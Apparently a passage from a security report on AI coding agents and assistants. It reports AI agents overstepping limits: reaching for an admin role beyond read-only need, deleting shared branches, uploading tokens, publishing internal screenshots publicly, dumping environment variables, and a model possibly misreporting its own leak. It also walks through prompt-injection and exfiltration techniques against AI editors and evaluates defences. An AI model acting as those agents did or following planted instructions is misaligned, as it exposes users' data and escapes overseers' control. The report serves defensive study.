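Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August 2025 updates. At least two other researchers had found it independently. An assessment dated 13 August in the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, lists no exploitation. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* names the affected product as Visual Studio 2022, in versions before 17.14.12. Rehberger's demonstration used Visual Studio Code, a different editor, which a company relying on this entry alone could have overlooked.

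Blocking that one setting would not have been enough, because Rehberger found other project files with similar power, such as those that define automatic tasks or add MCP servers. When a developer uses two agents, one may also be able to edit the other's settings. Rehberger would prefer that a person approve every file change before the agent saves it. Claude Code takes a narrower approach by giving extra protection to the files that control it, although bypass mode removes that protection too.

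### IDEsaster

Rehberger's finding was one case of a much wider problem. In December 2025, security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI code editors and assistants under the name IDEsaster (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in programming tools). The Hacker News (2025) reports that 24 of them had received CVE numbers. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk said his attack methods worked on every AI editor he tested.

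The attacks have three steps: planted text redirects the model, the model uses a tool that needs no approval, and the result triggers an ordinary editor feature, often one much older than the AI. For example, many editors fetch a description of a data file's format from a web address given in the file. An agent that has read a secret can write a new file with an address that points to the attacker's server and contains the secret. The editor then sends the secret to that server when it tries to fetch the description. In another group of attacks, the agent changes the setting for a helper program's location so that the editor runs the attacker's program instead.

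According to Marzouk, the makers of AI tools treated the editor's features as safe because they had existed for years. These features were fairly safe while only the developer could change the settings. The attacks that run code depended on automatic approval of file changes, which was the default for files inside the project, so a developer could be vulnerable without loosening any setting.

For Claude Code, the response to two of the attack types was a security warning. Warnings did not work well with developers before generative AI, so this response probably protects fewer people than a change to the product would.

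### Projects that bring their own settings

A coding agent should ask whether the developer trusts a downloaded project before it uses the project's settings. Corgea's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* describes a 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-33068, in which Claude Code read the settings first. A malicious project could select bypass mode in those settings, which made Claude Code skip the trust question. The Hacker News describes a similar flaw in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran the commands for a project's MCP servers at startup without asking.

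A project can also change after a developer has trusted it. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites an August 2025 advisory on the editor Cursor, in which the definition of an MCP server could be changed without a new approval once the developer had approved the server.

*Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public projects and found that 409 (15.4%) either approved a broad class of commands in advance or loaded an MCP package without fixing its version. Among the setups that used MCP, 24.5% loaded a package without a fixed version. The agent may then run the publisher's latest release, including a malicious update from a stolen account. These figures cover risky settings, not successful attacks, and most of the packages are probably harmless.

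### Personal assistants with broad access

Personal assistants have the same problem, but with private messages and accounts at risk. OpenClaw, the assistant that often turned up in Internet scans, accepts only local connections by default. This stops strangers from connecting directly, but doesn't protect against malicious instructions in an email the assistant reads. A connected mailbox alone can meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

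*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* also cites a security advisory that OpenClaw's developers published in March 2026. How much a misled assistant can reach depends on which accounts the owner has connected and which actions need confirmation, so fixing individual flaws doesn't change it.

One approval setting made a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, more serious. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assistant waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but didn't check that the click came from a person. Another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity high by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the assistant then read the data silently.

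### What a misled agent can reach in the cloud

Agents that run in the cloud don't have access to a developer's laptop, but companies often give them a role, a set of permissions to use the company's data and services, which may be more valuable. In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust published research on flaws in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running such agents. Smith (2026) explains in *A Package Name Was All It Took* that the flaws were in a function that installs extra Python packages in an agent's sandbox.

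The function put the package name into a text command, much as the insecure database code described earlier put a student's name into a query. It checked the name against an incomplete list of dangerous characters, so a specially written name could run other commands in the sandbox. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) adds that a name could also redirect the installation to an outsider's package server. Amazon tightened the check, but BeyondTrust's Sergio Garcia bypassed the new one too. The second fix, in July, made the system treat the whole name as plain text, much as placeholders do for a database.

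The commands stayed inside the sandbox, but if the customer had attached a role to it, an attacker could get the role's temporary credentials and use its permissions. This could have exposed as little as one folder of test data or, if the role had administrator rights, most of the company's cloud account.

AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises customers who can't update to keep untrusted or "model-generated" input away from the function, since an agent may choose the package name itself after reading a stranger's text. Agents may also seek too much access on their own. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude needed read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check stopped it.

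MEA Tech Watch's *AI Coding Agent Flaw Exposed* reports that BeyondTrust found a similar flaw in OpenAI's Codex, which let attackers use the name of a code branch to run commands and expose the user's GitHub access token. Again, the damage depended on how many code repositories the token could open.

### How people set approval

UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 local Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. Claude Code saves "don't ask again" answers in these files, so they show which actions users no longer check.

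| What the agent could do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Use a file-search command that can also run other programs | 29.0% |
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Exchange data with any web address through a download command | 21.3% |
| Upload code changes to GitHub or a similar site | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| Open a command shell and run anything | 2.6% |

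According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code in manual mode asks for permission before running a file search that deletes files or runs other programs, even if a general rule allows searches. The most common entry in the table is therefore less dangerous than it was.

Only 1.1% of the files had at least one rule refusing an action. This figure probably understates the use of refusal rules, because teams can keep them in a separate shared file. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) found 24,453 GitHub repositories with refusal rules for Claude Code, but that count doesn't show what share of projects have them. UpGuard's sample may also be unusual, because developers normally keep local settings files off GitHub. A settings file doesn't show whether the agent ran in a sandbox, where permission to delete files may do little harm.

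Anthropic, which can see its own users' behaviour more directly, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Most of these rules seem to be very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can do almost anything.

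Users also approve 97% of individual requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it sounds, because most requests are for routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

Anthropic ran a better test. It had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people get used to clicking yes. However, the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result to support a new product default. Developers may refuse dangerous commands more often on their own projects, but probably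 not often enough to make approval a reliable safeguard.

### What developers say about their own habits

Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 47.7% said they generally read requests carefully. But 33.6% reported skimming requests, 20.6% approving them by default, and 33.6% becoming less careful over time. People are poor judges of their own attention, so the experiment is probably a better measure of how often they miss something.

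Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that those who review code carefully don't necessarily approve actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Code review can't make up for careless approvals, because an agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

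Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The sample was not random, and the team discarded most of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished suspiciously fast. The survey is reasonable evidence that knowledge alone doesn't make people careful, but it doesn't show that knowing about problems leads them to review actions less closely.

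Some of the harm occurs because approval requests are unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. A request typically shows a command instead of what it will do to the user's files. If the command runs a script, the user can't judge it without opening the script. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate the risk of automatic approval per session.

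### The cost of asking and the cost of not asking

One reason to reduce approval requests is speed. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that constant approval defeats the purpose of using an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". An agent that has to wait for approval also can't work through a long task overnight. Anthropic reports that business users of its automatic approval mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although people who choose that mode may already have been more productive.

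The other argument is that too many requests make each one less useful. If people catch only a small share of dangerous commands after 50 requests, adding more may give them a false sense of control.

Broad permissions let an agent's mistakes do more damage, even with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's own work in which agents deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a production database. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to exploit the same permissions deliberately.

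Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and began making the default that August, is meant as a compromise. A second model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far, it missed 17%. The mode mainly helps the many people who don't check each action, and Anthropic acknowledged at the time of the earlier test that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every one.

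GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin took a more cautious view after testing prompt injection in Visual Studio Code. According to The Stack, he expected better models to eventually reduce the need for confirmations, but thought users still had to monitor agents carefully. The disagreement is partly about whether to assume that users pay attention. Stepankin's advice works for those who do, but Anthropic's figures suggest they are rare.

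The first evidence on letting people set their own rules in advance is discouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study by Salerno and colleagues in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than those who decided on each action themselves or left the decision to an automatic reviewer. Most of their rules told the agent to ask for permission, which they usually gave.

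## Incidents, leaked keys and breach surveys

### Data that coding agents exposed without an attacker

Coding agents with broad permissions have exposed real company data without anyone trying to mislead them. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that agents posted more than 13,000 internal images, including billing records, from over 300 organisations. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains the cause, which the security company Glow traced. Developers asked their agents for before-and-after pictures of a change. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach images to a proposed change, so the agents created public repositories, put the pictures there and linked to them.

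The agents evidently had permission to create public repositories, and few developers would have considered that a risk. The practice went on for a few months. Companies had trouble noticing it because 93% of the cases were under employees' personal accounts, and tools that search code for passwords don't look inside images. Heaton writes that nothing was stolen, but strangers could have copied the images without breaking in while they were public.

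*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article of 22 November, is much harder to assess. It describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead read all of the computer's environment variables, exposing live passwords. Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to programs. Developers often store keys there to keep them out of the code, and an agent that can run commands can usually read them.

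TechRadar tagged the article with the security company NordLayer and its product AI Scout, so the story probably comes from NordLayer. No original report or second account seems to be public. TechRadar's descriptions differ. One gives the missing file as the cause, while another mentions an assistant that repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. These may be two parts of one incident or two separate ones. The assistant's "confession" is weak evidence, because a model can misreport what it did. Without the assistant's logs, outsiders can't check which passwords it exposed, who received them or whether anyone used them.

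A controlled test suggests the behaviour is plausible. Kevin Roleke put fake secrets into six software projects and recorded everything that coding agents sent to their model providers. When he asked for help setting up a project, every agent sent at least one secret in every project on every run. If the TechRadar case was a leak of this kind, the passwords went to the model's provider, which is much less serious than publishing them.

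An agent that reads everything on a machine may find many secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through infected JavaScript packages. The 6,943 infected machines held 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. About 5% of the machines held more than 100 secrets each. However, most of the machines were automated build systems rather than developers' own computers.

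### Missing access rules in AI-built applications

Lovable builds web applications from plain-English descriptions. Many of these applications store their data with Supabase, a hosted database service, and the visitor's browser queries the database directly, using a key that anyone can see in the web page. Supabase intends this key to be public, because the database is supposed to check which rows each visitor may read.

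A row-level access rule makes that check. For a table of user profiles, it can take two lines, adapted here from Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757*:

```
ALTER TABLE profiles ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_profile ON profiles FOR SELECT USING (user_id = auth.uid());
```

The first line turns on the check, after which ordinary visitors can't read any rows. The second lets a logged-in user read the rows that carry her own user number. If both lines are missing, a visitor can change the browser's request for one profile into a request for the whole table. The application looks the same to its owner with or without these lines, so ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake.

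Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, reports discovering this problem on 20 March 2025 on Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. The flaw gave him access to the email addresses of about 500 users. He and his colleague Kody Low then checked 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase and found 303 inadequately protected database addresses in 170 (10.3%) of them. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

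The 10.3% figure could be too low, because the script visited only homepages and never logged in. It could also be too high if some owners meant their tables to be public, which the script had no way to check. Palmer worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable, so he had an interest in the result. But an engineer at Palantir found the same flaw independently.

Lovable confirmed on 24 March that it had received the first report. A month later it released a security scanner, but according to Palmer the scanner checked only whether a rule existed, so it would have passed a rule that let everyone read everything. On 24 May, more than nine weeks after the discovery, Palmer's team could still read Linkable's data and add a record marked "paid" without paying.

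Palmer's claim that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw is based on the Palantir engineer's public post of 14 April. The engineer had extracted people's debts, home addresses and API keys, apparently to warn others. This shows that an outsider accessed real personal data, but not that criminals did.

NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* marks the flaw as disputed because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Microsoft took a similar position when it called the Power Apps behaviour "by design". Lovable's position is weaker in one respect, because its product is meant for people who may never have heard of a row-level rule, and its software generates the code that sends the queries.

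The same mistake exposed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said he hadn't written any of its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database had no row-level access rules and let anyone read and change everything in it. The exposed data included 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained what appeared to be working keys for other services, such as OpenAI's.

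The 1.5 million tokens belonged to agents registered by only about 17,000 people. The tokens gave access only to Moltbook accounts, so the OpenAI keys were probably worth more to a thief. Write access was also dangerous, because an intruder could have edited popular posts to plant instructions for the thousands of agents that read them.

Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January 2026, and Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours later, after four rounds of fixes. It is less clear how long the database had been open before that. Wiz doesn't establish whether anyone misused the data, but security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had independently found the same fault. Since two outsiders found it so soon after the site became popular, others may have too.

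Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that some AI tools for building applications had an insecure default, which made new applications public unless the user changed the setting. The security company Red Access found the exposed applications, and Axios checked several. The data in them included a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, details of clinical trials across the UK, and a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with customers. Search engines had indexed many such applications, so people could find them by accident.

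### Keys found and keys that still work

GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked keys, monitors new public code on GitHub. It found 1,275,105 leaked keys for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Some of the increase reflects a 43% rise in public commits (saved sets of changes to code). GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services, so it probably caught keys it would previously have missed or classified differently.

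The total is a little uncertain. AI services accounted for 3.4% of the secrets that GitGuardian's service-specific detectors found, which works out to only about 540,000. The total is larger, presumably because it includes keys GitGuardian identified by other means.

These counts may include keys that no longer work, which are useless to a thief. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, which tell an AI application how to connect to its tool servers, and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) still worked at the time. They included database passwords and search service keys. The 8.8% is probably a minimum, because GitGuardian cannot test some kinds of key.

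Official setup guides caused part of this problem. GitGuardian found that guides for popular MCP servers show developers how to put keys directly into the configuration file, which developers then publish with the rest of their code. Android developers copied insecure examples in much the same way a decade earlier.

Leaked keys that work tend to stay valid for years. Of the keys that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier, so fewer than one in ten of the remaining keys stopped working during 2025. GitGuardian sometimes wrongly shortens this to "64% of secrets leaked in 2022", but the figure excludes leaked keys that weren't confirmed as valid.

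GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret in 2025, about twice the overall rate of 1.5%. But the 3.2% figure conflicts with its monthly figures, which peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, because a yearly average can't exceed the highest month. The trend is probably more reliable, and it shows the rate falling to 13 per 1,000 by December, about the same as for human developers. For much of the year, the Claude Code commits were also about twice as long, so their rate per line may never have been much higher.

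Coding agents have created new places for keys to leak. Claude Code, for example, saves "don't ask again" answers in a settings file, which can include a password if an approved command contained one. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 repositories. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), 1,122 were in local settings files, and another 1,160 were in places such as older versions of the code and saved conversations with agents.

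Developers also paste keys into the instruction files they write for agents. Radware's *The New .env* found that in two thirds of the repositories with such a leak, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. These developers apparently didn't expect strangers to read the agent's instructions. Some had published a Supabase administrative key, which bypasses row-level rules.

Few of these studies can trace a key to the person who misused it, but thieves clearly want such keys. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been collecting AI access tokens to use the models at the owners' expense, and there is already a market for stolen access.

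### What the breach surveys measure

IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* report gives the most quoted figure on AI incidents and access controls. Joos (2026) reports that 92% of companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems. In 2025, the figure was 97% among the 13% of organisations that reported a breach of an AI model or application (IBM, 2025).

The Ponemon Institute, which does the research for IBM, studied 602 organisations for the 2026 edition. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes interviews across 16 countries and 17 industries, and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that the breaches occurred between March 2025 and February 2026. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the 13% with an AI breach were only about 80 organisations. IBM called the group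 small, and the fall from 97% to 92% could easily be due to chance.

"Inadequate" is also a matter of judgement, and people whose company has just suffered a breach are likely to judge its controls harshly. The missing controls did not necessarily cause the incidents. Joos reports that the attackers got in through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service in only about one in five affected companies.

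The larger problem is that the 92% has nothing to be compared with. Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 100 had an AI incident, and suppose that 92 of those 100 lacked access controls. Whether the controls helped depends on the other 900:

| Share of the 900 incident-free companies without controls | Incident rate without controls | Incident rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.0% | 1.7% |
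| 92% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 97% | 9.5% | 22.9% |

All three rows are consistent with IBM's 92%. In the top row, companies without controls have ten times as many incidents as companies with them. In the middle row, controls make no difference, and in the bottom row, companies with controls do worse.

*AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) confirms that all 602 organisations in IBM's sample had suffered data breaches, so the sample can't be used to distinguish these cases. A comparison with the breached organisations whose AI systems were unaffected would help a little, but they may have weak controls too. There are good technical reasons to think that access controls prevent incidents, but the survey doesn't measure the size of that effect.

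Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* is based on cases rather than interviews. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents and more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Partner organisations supply much of the data. One of them, the Center for Internet Security, has contributed for 13 years, according to its *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

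Verizon's main findings on AI concern what employees do, so they offer no counterpart to IBM's 92%. Verizon's report found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Verizon's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45% as unapproved "shadow AI" use and says it tripled. A better sign of unapproved use is that 67% of users reach AI services through accounts that don't belong to the company, and they most often submit source code.

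ThaiCERT misreports another Verizon figure in its headline. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, with or without AI, but the headline gives 31% as the share involving AI-assisted exploitation.

### Which incidents become public

Researchers mostly find what they can test from outside. Anyone who opens a web page that uses Supabase can see its public key and check whether the access rules are missing, which helps explain why researchers found the problems in both Lovable and Moltbook. That kind of check would never find an internal agent that lets everyone in the company use its maker's access. Popular products also attract more attention, and Wiz looked at Moltbook just after it went viral.

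Counts of keys leaked in public code have the same limitation. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025, but in 32.2% of the internal ones. The internal repositories probably belong to its customers, who may not be typical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that public counts miss most leaked keys. An intruder or a manipulated AI agent inside a company could still reach the keys in its internal repositories.

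Breach notification laws mainly cover personal data. In the European Union, a company has to tell its regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, though the regulator doesn't have to publish the report. US state laws require companies to notify residents, mostly when a breach involves details such as Social Security or bank account numbers. These rules usually don't cover leaked source code or a stolen AI key that only leads to a large bill. Incidents like the exposure of customer records through an open MCP server are therefore more likely to become public than the theft of computing time, even if such theft is more common.

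Companies can also disclose only the breaches they notice, and they have reasons to say little beyond what the law or their customers require. WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, the three companies in Arghire's report, have a strong reason to disclose a breach because they all sell services to software developers, who may need to replace their own keys after one. The owner of a small application built with Lovable may have no security staff and no logs, and may not know that the law applies to her. Palmer says that Lovable hadn't meaningfully notified users by the time he published the flaw, so many owners probably never learned that their data had been open.

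## Tests of the remedies

Researchers can test a remedy by running the same attacks with it on and off. A breach report rarely shows whether a safeguard would have helped, because nobody can rerun the incident with the safeguard in place. Since an assistant that refused every request would stop every attack, a good test measures both the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the system still completes.

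### Safer defaults and enforced logins

The effect of a safer default should be fairly easy to measure, because researchers could count exposed systems before and after the change. Microsoft turned on login by default for new Copilot Studio agents, but its later list of common misconfigurations has no counts, so it doesn't show whether agents without a login became less common. The same evidence is missing for the default changes in MongoDB and Amazon S3.

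In tests by Hou and colleagues, Open WebUI, which has a login, answered far fewer requests from strangers than Ollama, which has none. The two programs also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a direct test of adding a login.

Properly measuring the effect of a new default looks feasible where servers reveal their version numbers, as most exposed n8n servers do. A scan could compare installations from before and after the change. It should also count owners who undo the default, as many OpenClaw users apparently did.

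A login stops strangers from connecting to an assistant, but they can still send it an email.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, assumes that planted text will sometimes fool a model and limits what the fooled model can do. Suppose an employee asks her assistant to tell Bob that a meeting is at 3 pm, and Bob's address is somewhere in a team channel. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use a similar example, in which the assistant first writes a short program like this:

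```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages, EmailAddress)
send_message(address, "The meeting is at 3 pm")
```

CaMeL then handles the request in five steps:

1. A planning model sees only the employee's request and writes the program. It never reads the channel.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the messages.
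3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the messages and looks for the address. It has no tools and can return only an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags. The policy is ordinary code, and it either allows or refuses the call.

If an attacker plants a message in the channel asking for the company's contracts, the quarantined model may attempt to send them, but it has no tool for doing so and the program has no such step. The attacker could still cause the model to return a false address for Bob. A policy can prevent this by blocking messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address came from the same channel, so the policy would also block the genuine message unless the employee confirms it.

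The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking and travel tasks and 629 attack cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as much text, which raises the cost of each task.

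CaMeL doesn't protect against a document that makes a summary misleading, because no forbidden action takes place. Its designers also showed two ways to leak private data indirectly. In one, an attacker learns something about a hidden value by causing an error. CaMeL also has difficulty with tasks in which an email determines the next step, such as "if this is a meeting request, add it to my calendar". It handles these by asking the user, so it still partly depends on people reading approval requests.

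Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any tool runs. This avoids starting tasks that a policy would later stop, and it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer. The check simplifies loops in the program, so it may reject some safe plans.

### A retest of a simpler system

Progent, another 2025 system, is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks each tool call against a set of rules, but a language model writes and updates the rules. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

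Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test three times with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on part of the benchmark. The task figures show how many ordinary tasks the agent completed while under attack.

| Type of work | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent | Tasks completed without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
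| Office email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent did very well on the banking tasks. On the office tasks, which most resemble an email assistant's work, it blocked about half the useful work and added no measurable security, because the small model did not follow the planted instructions even without Progent. Progent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

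The researchers then wrote an attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. The researchers acknowledge that their attack may have been weak, since disguising the instruction as harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, so they have some interest in a good result.

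*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a more flexible design, in which one agent explores the untrusted material and passes only short hints to a second agent, which can act. In tests on three benchmarks, this greatly reduced successful attacks and kept much of the original agent's usefulness. Developers can adjust the balance between security and usefulness by changing how much the hints may contain. Unlike CaMeL's separation of plan and data, the design offers no formal guarantee, because a hint could itself contain an attack.

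### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to build agents that follow this principle to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | Main cost or remaining risk |
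|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can't handle requests the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside data | Planted text can still change the content of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still get itself wrongly selected |
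| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text, and another model acts without seeing it | The text the first model produces may still be false or harmful |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program in advance, as in CaMeL | The same risk to content as in "plan, then execute" |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | It mainly protects against the user's own text |

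Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support these patterns with arguments and ten worked cases but do not measure attack rates. They expect a fixed plan to make an email and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what an email contains. But if the user is replying to the attacker, planted text could still make the assistant hide private data in the reply, for example in invisible characters.

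Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three abilities during one session: reading untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. An email assistant could meet the rule by reading only messages from trusted senders, having no access to real private data, or sending email only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

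The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers harmful actions, such as the attack that made Gemini operate a boiler. An agent may change its combination of abilities during a session. For instance, it could search the web first and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

Meta reports no tests of the rule. The rule's weakest part is probably the fallback to human approval, because few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

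### Filters and model training

Developers can also use filters to look for planted instructions or train a model to ignore them. Anthropic published detailed results for both in its September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's filters, called probes, inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a check on actions before the model takes them.

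The card's best result is on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions. When Claude Fable 5.1 ran without filters designed for prompt injection, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success within 15 attempts. Among the other companies' models tested, the lowest rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

The results were worse in coding tests against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios. The figures below are all for Fable 5.1 and give the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

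| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection filters | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browsing, with auto mode as the added protection | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

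Against the stronger attacker, filters stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test deliberately harsh, because real attackers can't usually practise on the exact target or try 200 times unnoticed.

The browser result comes closest in the card to testing a safer default, because auto mode is now standard in Claude Code, but the test ran in a different product, Claude Cowork. The result is weaker than it looks because the attacks were developed against an older model and not adapted to auto mode. Even if the scenarios represented ordinary use, zero successes in 110 would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3%.

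A filter meant to prevent help with hacking also seems to have weakened another safeguard. It passed about 64% of the requests in the harder coding test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks in the requests that were passed on, because the filter may have passed on the more dangerous ones.

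Scores also change when the benchmark does. The Decoder reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the model had a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September card, which includes 670 more attacks, the model's rate was 4.8%.

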